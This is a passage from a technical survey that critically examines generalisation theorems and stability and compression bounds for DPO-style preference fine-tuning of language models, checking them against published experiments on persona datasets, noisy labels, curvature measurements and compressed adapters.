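Im and Li replace these exact points with clusters. Concept k has one cluster of aligned statements around b + c_k and one of misaligned statements around b − c_k. The vector b is common to all concepts, and the c_k have length 1 and stand at right angles to b and to each other. Within a cluster, each of the d features has Gaussian noise with standard deviation v. The training set contains Q statements from each cluster, so n = 2KQ. The theorems require that

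- the length of b lies between 1/4 and 1/2;
- all statements in a cluster have the same answers, no two concepts use the same pair of answers, and no token occurs more than 1/(4‖b‖²) times across the answers, a limit between 1 and 4;
- v is at most 1/(32√Q);
- d is at most 5Q.

The training theorem states that, with high probability, every training margin lies between β²αT/(8K) and 5β²αT/K until αT reaches K ln 3/(5β²). At that point all training margins are between 0.027 and 1.10, so the policy ranks every training pair correctly. In the two-concept example, αT reaches this limit at step 44, where the actual margin is 0.21.

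A margin of 1.10 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 3^(1/β), or about 59,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy favoured the wrong answer by more than this factor, the tuned policy still favours it.

The generalisation theorem adds the condition Q ≥ 40 and bounds the error rate on new pairs at the same stopping point:

error rate ≤ 2KQ² · e^(−Q/45).

This bound falls below 5% at about 880 statements per cluster for ten concepts and about 1,110 for a thousand. Im and Li conclude that the number of samples per value must grow logarithmically with the number of values.

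The word "must" is too strong, because an upper bound on the error shows how many samples are enough, not how many are necessary. In the two-concept example, where the clusters have no spread, one statement per cluster would be enough for any number of concepts.

Q is misleading even as a sufficient number. In the appendix's general version of the theorem, the exponent depends on the spread v, and Q appears only in the factor Q² in front. The main text then sets v = 1/(32√Q), which turns a term in 1/v² into a term in Q. The bound therefore improves with more data only because the theorem assumes tighter clusters for larger datasets. If the spread stays fixed, doubling Q makes the bound four times worse. The tightness of the clusters, 1/v², and not Q itself, has to grow with log K.

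The phrase "with high probability" also needs a number. The main text gives a failure probability of

8KQ^(9/4) · exp( −min( c√Q/5, Q^(3/4)/256 ) ),

with an unspecified constant c. For ten concepts this exceeds 1 until Q is at least 160,000, so at 880 statements per cluster the theorem as stated guarantees nothing. The appendix version is sharper. With the same spread, its explicit term falls below 1 at about 3,200 statements per cluster or fewer, depending on how many concepts share a token, but another term again contains an unspecified constant.

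An extension allows the concept vectors to be slightly non-orthogonal. At the largest spread that the main text allows, the cosine between any two of them can be at most about 0.003.

### Tests on persona statements

Im and Li tested the theory on Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 statements that fit and 500 that do not for each persona. They asked the model whether each statement was something it would say. They trained on 90% of the statements and tested on the rest, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen personas, which ranged from agreeableness to a desire for no human oversight.

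In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, the training margins grew faster when there were fewer personas, and margins on new statements followed similar curves. This happened both when Im and Li trained only the last layer and when they trained the whole network. Full fine-tuning of two other open models gave these final results:

| Personas | Mistral-7B: test error | Mistral-7B: training margin | Qwen3-8B: test error | Qwen3-8B: training margin |
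|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.99 | 0.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

A straight line fits the test errors well, with R² of 0.95 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen. But each line is fitted to only four points, and each row uses a different random set of personas, some of which may be harder to learn.

The margins agree with the theory only roughly. If all runs took the same number of steps, the formula from the two-concept example would predict that going from one persona to eight lowers the margin from 1.99 to 0.46 for Mistral and from 0.65 to 0.10 for Qwen. If all runs made the same number of passes over their data, it would predict no change. The measured declines fall between these two predictions. Plain gradient descent is also a poor model of AdamW, the optimiser used in these runs.

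The policies also moved far from where they started in these runs. Im and Li used β = 0.01, so a margin of 1.99 means the log-probability ratio of the two answers changed by 199. Mistral's margins also exceeded 1.10, the largest margin the theorems cover.

The experiments violate the theorems' conditions in other ways:

- With 450 training statements per cluster, the error bound is 18 for a single persona, and therefore vacuous.
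- Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, but the condition d ≤ 5Q allows only 2,250.
- The embeddings vary too much within a persona. Their average squared distance from the persona's mean is 0.23 after scaling to length 1, about fifty times what the theorems allow.
- The common component is probably too large. The theorems limit the average cosine similarity between personas to 0.2, whereas Im and Li describe the measured similarity as high.
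- All personas use the same two answers.

Using the same answers does less harm than the theorem's condition suggests. Another persona's aligned statements contribute 2‖b‖² to a margin and its misaligned statements contribute −2‖b‖², so they cancel in a balanced dataset. The large spread within each persona is a more serious concern. In the idealised model, adding concepts slows the margins but never reverses them, so the rising test error must come from something the model leaves out, such as overlap between personas.

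### Noisy labels

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than a quarter of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are noisy. They model the noise in two ways. In one, each label flips with probability p, regardless of the prompt. In the other, labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with all reward differences divided by a constant, so flips are most common when the two responses are close in quality. They measure error against the correct labels, so the error rate can be low even when many training labels are wrong.

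The margin equation shows why this is possible. A flipped label reverses the sign of A_ij. If a share p of each kind of statement in the two-concept example has flipped labels, the average influence on a correctly labelled statement at the start of training is 1 − 2p instead of 1. At p = 0.3, its margin grows in the same direction as with clean labels, but 40% as fast. Learning breaks down when 1 − 2p is small enough that chance differences between samples, which shrink like 1/√n, can outweigh it.

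The noise theorem covers one concept with two clusters of feature vectors of length 1. The clusters follow the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. Let a be their concentration, which is 0 for points spread evenly over the sphere and grows as the clusters tighten. Training must be short enough that the boundary between the two answers hardly turns from the direction that the first gradient sets. If the clusters are far enough apart and

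p ≤ 1/2 − C_1 · ((2 + a)/a) · √(ln n / n),

then, with probability at least 1 − 4/n − 8/(n²d²),

error rate ≤ C_2 · exp( −d·a² / (5(2 + a)) ).

C_2 is a constant, and C_1 depends on the distance between the clusters and the length of training. Below the noise limit, the bound does not depend on p. For loose clusters, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(a²(1 − 2p)²), up to logarithmic factors, so raising the share of flipped labels from 30% to 40% requires about four times as much data.

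Im and Li also prove that the expected error is exactly 50% at p = 1/2, for any clusters and any n. Flipping every label turns the trained policy into its opposite, so the expected errors at p and at 1 − p add up to 100%. This symmetry makes the error curve nearly straight around p = 1/2.

"Far enough apart" is an extreme condition. The full theorem requires the directions of the two cluster means to be more than 157° apart, and the tangent of half that angle to be at most √(ln n). Together, these conditions require more than 26 billion training pairs. The noise limit raises the requirement to about a trillion, even when no labels are wrong. The conditions are this strict because Im and Li's proof treats every deviation from a cluster's mean as if it pointed straight at the boundary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of a random deviation points in other directions.

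Real embeddings are far less separated than this. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average length is about 140, and the distance between the mean embeddings of aligned and misaligned statements is 5 for the persona "desire to remove safety precautions" and 18 for "willingness to make acausal trades". If both measurements use the same scale, the angle between the means is only about 2° for the first persona and 8° for the second.

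The experiments therefore test the mechanism rather than the theorem. Im and Li first trained a linear model on simulated clusters with 512 dimensions and up to 2,000 samples, repeating each setting 100 times. Accuracy was more robust to label noise when the clusters were tighter or the dataset was larger, and it fell almost linearly to 50% as p approached 1/2.

They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on each of the two personas for two passes, at most 18 updates, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy held up at higher noise rates for the better-separated persona. The pattern was similar for DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m). An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both personas more widely and was more robust. A three-billion-parameter model separated them less and was less robust.

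Im and Li suggest that developers measure this separation before training and, if it is small, choose a noise-robust loss. The results support this advice, although two personas and three related models are a small sample.

### The same example under stability

Stability theorems do not assume that the data is clustered or that concepts are orthogonal. In this single-token setting, bounded features are enough for the convex theorem to apply. However, stability does not predict how well the policy will fit its training pairs, while Im and Li's training theorem predicts that every training margin will be positive.

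A developer can also measure the training margins after the run, then use stability and the ramp loss to bound the ranking error. In the two-concept example, the gradients of the loss and of the margin have length at most L = 0.1 · √2 · √1.25 ≈ 0.16. Over T = 44 steps of size α = 1, replacing one pair changes any margin by at most 2L²αT/n ≈ 2.2/n. All training margins are 0.21, so a ramp that reaches zero at 0.21 gives a training loss of zero. The expected error rate on new pairs is therefore at most 2.2/(0.21n), or about 10.6/n.

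With 800 statements per cluster, n is 3,200 and the stability bound is 0.3%, compared with 4.9% from the formula in Im and Li's generalisation theorem. With 1,600 per cluster, the stability bound is 0.2% and their formula gives about four in a billion. Their exponential bound is smaller for large datasets, but only if the clusters become tighter as the dataset grows.

Stability bounds also apply when labels are flipped at random with probability p. Suppose that after training on noisy labels, every correctly labelled training pair has a margin beyond the end of the ramp. The flipped pairs then contribute an average ramp loss of at most p, so the expected error rate on new noisy labels is at most p + ε_stab, where ε_stab is the stability term for the ramp loss. Since a flip turns a correct ranking into an apparent mistake and vice versa, the expected error rate against the correct labels is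 at most ε_stab/(1 − 2p). At p = 0.3, the noise makes the bound 2.5 times larger. This calculation requires flips independent of the prompt and the responses, so it does not apply when labellers make more mistakes on difficult comparisons.

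## What do the bounds say about a real fine-tuning run?

DPO learning rates can be as low as 5·10⁻⁷, but even at that rate the stability bound depends heavily on the smoothness constant s of the loss. Suppose that plain SGD makes one pass over 60,000 preference pairs at this rate, one pair at a time, and that no gradient is longer than L = 10. The total step size αT is then 0.03, and the constant-step bound for non-convex losses is about 0.0001 if s is 10, about 0.09 if s is 300, and 36 million if s is 1,000. To know which value applies to an actual run, we need the curvature of its loss, as well as its batch size and optimiser.

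### A published recipe

Kruzhilov fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, on 61,054 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. Training used LoRA adapters (33 million trainable parameters), the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 5·10⁻⁷, batches of 16 pairs and six epochs. With β = 0.001, the policy clearly learned.

Batches of 16 reduce an epoch to 3,816 updates and six epochs to 22,896. The table treats these as plain SGD updates at a constant learning rate, still with L = 10.

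| Smoothness s | Batch of 1, one epoch | Batch of 16, one epoch | Batch of 16, six epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00012 | 0.000006 | 0.00004 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.000008 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 36 million | 0.00002 | 0.31 |

Larger batches improve the bound only because they mean fewer updates at the same learning rate, but developers tend to raise the rate along with the batch size. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a comparison of LoRA variants, found that the best learning rate grows roughly in proportion to the batch size, and raising the rate that much cancels the benefit.

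A bigger problem with the table is that the bound is small because plain SGD would learn almost nothing at this learning rate. Near the start of training, Kruzhilov logged a batch gradient of length 0.000089 at β = 10⁻⁶. Gradients at the reference policy are proportional to β, so the length at β = 0.001 is about 0.089. One SGD step lowers the batch loss by roughly α times the squared gradient length, or 4·10⁻⁹. If the gradients kept this length, all 22,896 steps would lower the loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6930.

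### Why Adam's learning rate is misleading

AdamW learns at this rate because it rescales every parameter's gradient. For each parameter θ_j it keeps a running average a_j of recent gradients and a running average q_j of their squares. Apart from weight decay, the update is

θ_j ← θ_j − α · a_j / ( √q_j + 10⁻⁸ ).

A gradient of length 0.089 spread over 33 million parameters has a root-mean-square size of about 0.000015 per parameter. Dividing the nominal rate of 5·10⁻⁷ by this number gives an effective rate of about 0.03, which is 65,000 times larger. The true factor is somewhat smaller, because gradients from different batches partly cancel in a_j but not in q_j.

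Kruzhilov's SGD runs support this estimate. For the same model and dataset at β = 0.01, the SGD learning rate was 0.001, or 2,000 times the AdamW rate. The calculation above gives AdamW an effective rate of 0.003 at that β, about three times the SGD rate.

If we treat the AdamW run as SGD with a learning rate of 0.03, its total step size is about 700 instead of 0.011. With L = 0.1, the constant-step bound becomes vacuous once s exceeds about 0.014. This is only a rough guide, since the theorem does not cover Adam.

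Adam also changes how a single pair affects the run. In plain SGD, each pair in a batch of 16 contributes a sixteenth of the update. In Adam, a pair with a very long gradient can set the direction of the whole update, much as it can under per-batch clipping. Its gradient also enters Adam's running average of squared gradients, which rescales later updates, even on batches that don't contain the pair. But with the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, no parameter can move by more than about 3.2α in one step. This limits the pair's effect on each step even if the loss has no finite Lipschitz constant.

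Lowering β also helps less under Adam than under plain SGD. Under plain SGD, it shrinks both the steps and the effect of a parameter change on the loss, so the convex bound falls with β². Adam cancels the reduction in step size unless β is extremely small. The distance between two runs can then be the same at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.01, and lowering β only reduces how much that distance affects the loss.

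Adam also changes which curvature matters. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hessian after Adam's rescaling, which magnifies curvature along parameters with small gradients. A stability theorem for Adam would have to limit both this rescaled curvature and how much changing one preference pair can alter the rescaling.

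### A run that the theorem comes closer to describing

Kruzhilov also trained the same model with plain SGD on 36,299 pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer3. These runs took 9,078 steps in batches of 24, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0002 and summed to 0.91 over all steps. At β = 0.01, the validation log-probability ratios moved by 75 on average, which is a reward margin of 0.75. So the model does learn with this recipe, which uses the same optimiser as the theorem.

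For β = 0.01, the logged gradients imply a batch gradient of length about 1.25 at the start of training. The gradients of single pairs are probably longer, because they partly cancel when averaged. If the 24 gradients in the batch pointed in unrelated directions, each would be about √24 ≈ 4.9 times as long as their average, or about 6. With L = 6, the convex bound is 0.0018.

But the loss is not convex, and the constant-step bound rises above 1 once s exceeds about 9. With L = 1.25 instead, this threshold rises only to 13. Within this range the exact gradient length hardly matters, and the answer depends almost entirely on the curvature.

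The gradients also change scale during training. Kruzhilov divided out β and the factor σ(−m) and found that the remaining part, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the log-probability ratios, grew from about 250 to over 360 during the first epoch in two of the HelpSteer3 runs. A value of L measured at the reference policy would already be too small by then.

### Measured gradients and curvature

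Few curvature measurements exist for preference losses. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) estimated the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the output-layer Hessian for a DPO-tuned model. Averaged over training batches, they were 149.6 and −143.1. In the earlier 500-token example, where each summary vector had length 1, the negative curvature could not exceed 25 in magnitude.

In that example, replacing s in the exponent with the negative curvature alone made the bound useful. The same change would help little here, because the negative curvature is almost as large as the positive. At a total step size of 0.91, a curvature of 143 gives an exponent of 130, which makes the bound vacuous by more than fifty orders of magnitude.

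The loss may be smoother for LoRA adapters. *Learning Rate Matters* measured its curvature for adapters on the query matrices in Qwen3-0.6B before training. With standard LoRA, the largest eigenvalue was 4.7 in layer 20 and 0.2 in layer 26. Other ways of initialising the adapters raised the layer 20 value to as much as 297. These figures are for ordinary next-token loss, averaged over tokens. DPO instead sums over the tokens of each response and multiplies by βσ(−m). For 500 tokens and β = 0.01, this increases the curvature by a factor of about 2.5 at the start of training. A curvature of 4.7 would become about 12, close to where the bound for the HelpSteer3 run becomes vacuous.

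The true value for the whole model could be much larger, because an eigenvalue computed for one layer cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian, and the layers interact strongly. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) multiplied random vectors by the full Hessian and by an approximation that ignores curvature between layers. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on code, the approximation's average error was 121% of the correct result, and the two results pointed in almost unrelated directions.

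Gradients can also be far longer than 10. *Learning Where It Matters* recorded a peak gradient length of about 357 when training with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares average log-probabilities per token and has no reference policy. This was a batch gradient, so at least one pair in that batch had a gradient at least as long. With L = 357 instead of 10, every bound above grows by a factor of about 1,300. SimPO scales its loss differently, so this number does not apply directly to DPO.

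Long gradients and high curvature also tend to occur together. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured each pair's curvature along its own gradient in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, using another relative of DPO. High-curvature pairs were involved in a gradient spike, defined as more than twice the running median, in 21% of their steps, compared with 5% for low-curvature pairs.

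Smoothness may also depend on the learning rate. Kalra and colleagues describe how, in long runs of gradient descent at a constant rate, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/α and stay there. In that case, a smaller α would lead to a larger s. If we set s = 2/α, the factor (1 + αs)^T becomes 3^T, and the bound in the opening example passes 1 after about 20 steps. But at α = 5·10⁻⁷, 2/α is 4 million, far above the curvature measured after DPO, so a short fine-tuning run may end long before the curvature reaches that level.

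L and s must hold for every pair and every parameter setting that the run might reach, so these measurements give only lower limits on them. They can show that a bound is vacuous, but not that a small bound is valid.

### Measured overfitting

The theory leaves a wide range, so it helps to look at how much DPO overfits in practice. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in model responses, trained Qwen3-8B for five epochs on 23,530 rows with β = 0.1. The task was to predict whether people preferred one response, the other, or neither. No question appeared in both the training and test data. Kruzhilov reports validation losses over six epochs for two smaller models. The table shows one run of Ministral-3B on UltraFeedback (β = 0.01) and one of Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF (β = 0.005).

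| Epochs | LLMAdBench accuracy, labelled ads | LLMAdBench accuracy, unlabelled ads | UltraFeedback validation loss | HH-RLHF validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 36.5% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 47.9% | 46.6% | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| 2 | 49.5% | 54.4% | 0.674 | 0.634 |
| 3 | 50.2% | 55.8% | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 50.8% | 55.4% | 0.665 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 50.5% | 55.8% | 0.664 | 0.646 |
| 6 | – | – | 0.662 | 0.661 |

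Most of the gain in accuracy comes in the first two epochs, and further training does little harm. The loss on UltraFeedback is still falling after six epochs. On HH-RLHF, which has noisier labels, the loss is lowest after two epochs, and further training reverses almost half of the improvement. Whether extra epochs cause overfitting depends on the dataset, the model and the learning rate. A worst-case bound that depends only on L, s, n and the step sizes cannot reflect the difference in label noise.

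We can also estimate the generalisation gap for HH-RLHF. Kruzhilov made two runs with different combinations of β and learning rate. Their final training losses were 0.62 and 0.53, but both validation losses were 0.66, so the gaps were about 0.04 and 0.13. These estimates are rough because each training loss comes from a single logged step and each setting had only one seed.

The gap also reflects memorisation, because in the swapping proof the expected gap equals the average amount by which training on a pair lowers the loss on that pair. A gap of 0.13 therefore means that including a pair in the training set lowers its loss by about 0.13 on average. Comparing training and validation loss measures this average form of replace-one stability without retraining. It also gives a lower limit on ε_stab, which is at least as large as the expected gap.

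We can use this to check a calculated bound. In both HH-RLHF runs, the total step size was at most 180, for 159,700 pairs. With L = 1, which is close to the batch gradient norms in the HelpSteer3 run, the convex bound is 0.002. If the gap of 0.13 is even roughly right, this bound is too small by a factor of about sixty, probably because some pairs have much larger gradients than the batch average and the loss is not convex.

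*Learning Where It Matters* provides some evidence that sensitive pairs contribute more to overfitting. The paper ranks pairs by how much their margins fall after a small shared change to the parameters, then trains SimPO on different subsets. Training on the most sensitive 70% of pairs gave a validation accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 74.7% for the least sensitive 70%, even though the sensitive subsets produced the largest drops in training loss. With 30% subsets, half of the training steps on the most sensitive pairs had gradient norms above 100, compared with none on the least sensitive pairs.

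A policy's win rate can deteriorate during training, as can its loss on new pairs. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the DPO policy's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, and stopping at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint. A stability bound on the DPO loss, however tight, would not have predicted this.

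### What happens when the training pairs change?

The direct way to study ε_stab is to replace one pair, retrain with the same seed and compare the two policies. Hardt and colleagues did this for small networks, but none of the preference-tuning studies above does. The experiment is slow with a four-billion-parameter model. One epoch on HelpSteer3 took Kruzhilov about 12 hours, so two six-epoch runs would take about 150 hours and test only one of the replacements that ε_stab covers. Small differences in GPU arithmetic could also hide the effect of a single pair unless the experimenter repeated each run.

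Influence functions offer a cheaper estimate. If training has reached a minimum where the Hessian H of the average loss is positive definite, removing pair z_i changes the loss on pair z by approximately

(1/n) · ∇ℓ(θ; z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z_i).

The effect is large if the two gradients share a direction in which the loss is nearly flat, because the rest of the data barely constrains the parameters along it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) computes scores of this kind for DPO. It uses the exact Hessian for a log-linear policy but has to approximate for a neural one, because the loss is non-convex and training stops after finitely many steps, so H may have negative eigenvalues. A language model's Hessian is also too large to store, even when only the LoRA parameters are trainable. The scores can help rank pairs, but they do not bound the effect of retraining. Granziol and Juarev's results are another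 reason for caution about influence methods that ignore curvature between layers.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) changed many pairs at once by running DPO on pairs chosen by several selection rules. Two of the training sets shared only 15% of their pairs, yet the tuned policies scored 0.770 and 0.758 on answer quality. The policy trained on pairs from a third rule scored only 0.571, although that rule had looked best for choosing answers at inference time.

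The similar scores do not show that DPO is uniformly stable, because two policies can have the same average score and still disagree on many individual pairs. The drop to 0.571 does not show instability either, because many small effects can add up when a large part of the dataset changes. The paper concludes that heavy overlap between training sets guarantees similar objectives and similar short training runs, but guarantees similar final policies only when the overlap is nearly complete. The reason it gives is that Hardt and colleagues' bound grows with training length.

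### The random-label objection

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly with the same settings that worked for the true labels, although no network could do better than chance on new random labels. Uniform stability takes a supremum over all datasets, so a training procedure has the same ε_stab whether the labels are true or random. If the procedure can memorise random labels, ε_stab must be large, and the bound is too loose to be useful for the true labels either.

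The preference version of this argument comes with a number. Suppose a coin flip decides which response in each pair counts as preferred. On new pairs, a margin of m is then equally likely to help or to hurt, and the expected loss is

½ log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ log(1 + e^m) ≥ log 2 ≈ 0.693.

If the policy reaches an average training loss of 0.40 on such data, the expected gap and ε_stab are both at least 0.29. The same lower bound on ε_stab applies when the developer uses the same recipe with real labels.

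This suggests a test that takes much less compute than replacing pairs one at a time. A developer can shuffle the labels, run the recipe once and subtract the final training loss from 0.693. Apart from chance variation between runs, ε_stab is at least this difference. The test can also show that a bound uses constants that are too small. For example, a bound of 0.0001 implies that the recipe cannot bring the expected training loss on coin-flip labels below 0.6930.

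The objection therefore does not rule out every use of uniform stability. A short run with small effective steps may be unable to memorise random labels, in which case ε_stab can be small. It is harder to explain why a recipe that can memorise random labels still generalises well from real ones, and the explanation must use some property of the real data.

### Can any bound be tight?

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for overparameterised models, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true population loss for every algorithm and every data distribution.

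Suppose the politer response wins in all 60,000 training pairs. Labellers may prefer politeness in general, or they may prefer it only on these prompts and have arbitrary preferences on others. The training set and the tuned policy could be identical in both cases, even though the population losses are very different. A valid bound has to hold in both cases, so it is loose if the preference is general.

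Stability bounds also use knowledge of the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off for such bounds. If an overparameterised algorithm learns well on certain families of distributions, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions. The result still allows a bound that is tight for one kind of data, but that bound needs an assumption about the data or evidence about them beyond the training set.

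The usual remedy is to make the stability bound depend on the data. Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound depends on the curvature, gradient noise and excess loss at the starting point. For DPO, however, these quantities do little to distinguish real labels from random ones. Every margin is zero at the reference policy, so flipping a label reverses a pair's gradient but leaves its length unchanged. For a log-linear policy, the curvature doesn't change either. The gradient noise is slightly larger with random labels, because the average gradient is then zero. But the starting loss is then already the lowest achievable, so the excess loss is zero, which tightens the bound even though the policy can learn nothing from random labels.

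Bounds that depend on the training loss are somewhat better in principle. Schliserman and Koren's bound for log-linear policies is proportional to the average training loss along the run, which falls faster when the labels agree. The advantage may be small on noisy preference data. If the training loss in the UltraFeedback run above was close to its validation loss, it stayed near 0.66, about 5% below the loss from random guessing.

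The evidence so far does not show that pretraining makes the loss flatter, so fine-tuning may not start in a flat region, even though it starts from a good model. Kalra and colleagues measured the smallest learning rate at which one more step would increase the loss, and converted it into a measure of curvature. For OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public checkpoints, this curvature fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the stage after it. Granziol and Juarev found large negative Hessian eigenvalues in an open model with 120 billion parameters, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss they measured.

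Both studies used next-token prediction, and the DPO loss could behave differently even when training starts from the same model. Kalra and colleagues' method needs fewer than ten evaluations of the loss for each measurement, so a developer could repeat it throughout a DPO run. But it measures curvature only in the direction of the next update, while s has to cover every direction.

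## Which other methods give usable bounds for large models?

A stability bound for a real DPO run depends on a smoothness constant that developers can't measure over the whole run, and the bound is vacuous at plausible values of that constant. Several other methods don't require smoothness and bound the generalisation gap in terms of a quantity the developer can count or choose, such as the size of the file that stores the weight update, the number of comparisons made on the dataset, the amount of noise in training, or the rank of a LoRA adapter.

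### Bits in the weight update

If we fix a policy before seeing the data and losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability that the policy's population loss exceeds its average loss on n examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). A tuned policy depends on the data, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. The argument still works if, before seeing the data, we divide the permitted failure probability δ among all the policies that training could produce.

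*PAC-Bayes compression* divides it by description length. A policy whose weight update takes C bits to write down gets a share of δ · 2^(−C). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share gives

gap ≤ √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The shares add up to at most δ if no update's code is the beginning of another's, which costs a few extra bits.

This bound holds for all policies at once, so it applies however the developer found the one in use, whatever the optimiser, number of epochs or curvature of the loss. For a gap of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the update can take up at most about one bit for every 35 examples, or 1,700 bits for 60,000 preference pairs. An ordinary LoRA adapter is far too large. Kruzhilov's had 33 million trainable parameters, and even at one bit per parameter the formula gives a vacuous gap of about 14.

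The random-label objection does not apply here because the bound depends on the length of the update in bits. An update that fits 60,000 coin-flip labels needs about 60,000 bits, so the formula guarantees only that the error rate on new pairs is at most 59%, which is worse than guessing. The same training recipe can still have a small bound on real labels if a short update fits them.

### Bounds for verifiable rewards

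In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compressed the update enough to get useful bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model. They trained it separately on maths, programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries).

The reward on a prompt is random because the model samples its response, and there are far too many possible responses to average over. Zhu and colleagues handle this with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, they draw independent noise from a Gumbel distribution for every item in the vocabulary, add it to the model's scores, and pick the item with the highest total. This reproduces the model's sampling probabilities exactly. Once we know the noise, the response is a fixed function of the prompt and the weights, so the noise can count as part of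 the data. With n prompts, k sampled responses to each and rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

population reward ≥ average reward − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

The 1 in the first bracket accounts for new prompts, and the 1/√k accounts for the limited number of responses. They used k = 64, so the 1/√k term makes the penalty only an eighth larger.

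To get a short update, they first trained an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning. They then trained a much smaller adapter to imitate it, using the small adapter's own responses and the large adapter's token probabilities. Only the small adapter counts toward the bound, so exploration with the large one doesn't loosen it.

The small adapter uses TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix by a combination of 16 fixed random patterns. Training chooses only the 16 coefficients for each matrix, or 3,984 numbers across the 249 adapted matrices. Zhu and colleagues rounded each number to one of five levels and compressed the result to less than a kilobyte. They tried ten different numbers of levels and used four bits to record their choice. They estimated the average reward from 4,096 random training prompts, which adds 0.022 to the penalty. The last column below follows from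 their formula at 95% confidence.

| Domain | Training prompts | Bits in the update | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the tuned model's. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the ordinary LoRA models. Without the imitation step, the bounds were 15% lower on average, and ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds even at rank 1.

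These rewards come from automatic checks, such as unit tests, rather than human preferences. The theorem would also apply to a reward model with bounded output trained on other data, but it would then guarantee a high score from the reward model, not a high rate of human approval.

### Could compression work for preference pairs?

The closest result so far concerns safety judges, models that decide whether a response to a prompt is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned five such models on four benchmarks of labelled prompt–response pairs. Their most compact adapter learns one number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, storing these numbers at two bits each takes 64 bits, but the scales needed to decode them take another 512. Sharing one scale across all layers reduces the total from 576 to 80 bits.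 The shared-scale version gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. Across the models, tightness depended more on the size of the update than on the size of the base model.

The method transfers easily to DPO, because computing a reward margin requires no sampling. Suppose a policy misranks 30% of 60,000 training pairs. With an update of 3,426 bits, the shortest that Zhu and colleagues achieved, the compression bound guarantees an error rate of at most 44% on new pairs. With their longest update, the limit is 52%, which is worse than random guessing. Lamb and colleagues use a sharper formula, which would give about 32% for an 80-bit update.

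It is unknown whether so few bits can teach a model human preferences. Lamb and colleagues started from models that were already capable safety judges and needed only a small adjustment. A general language model might need a longer update or end with a training error well above 30%.

The base model also has to be independent of the examples, as Lamb and colleagues state explicitly. Zhu and colleagues took their maths problems from public collections, so the base model may have seen some of them in pretraining. If so, the proof does not apply. DPO has a similar problem. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe that begins with supervised training on responses from the preference dataset. The reference policy then depends on the data, and the bound would have to account for that training as well.

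A held-out test set gives tighter bounds than any of these. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for prompts not used in training, which has no description-length term. With 4,096 new problems and 64 responses to each, the penalty is 0.024, compared with 0.109 for their maths model. Setting aside less than 1% of the maths dataset would have given a much better guarantee.

Lamb and colleagues give two reasons for using a compression bound rather than a held-out one. Labelled safety data can be too scarce to set any aside, and a held-out bound depends only on the measured error and the sample size, so it can't be used to explain why a model generalises. A compression bound also holds for every policy at once, so the developer can pick the best of many training runs without a further correction for the selection.

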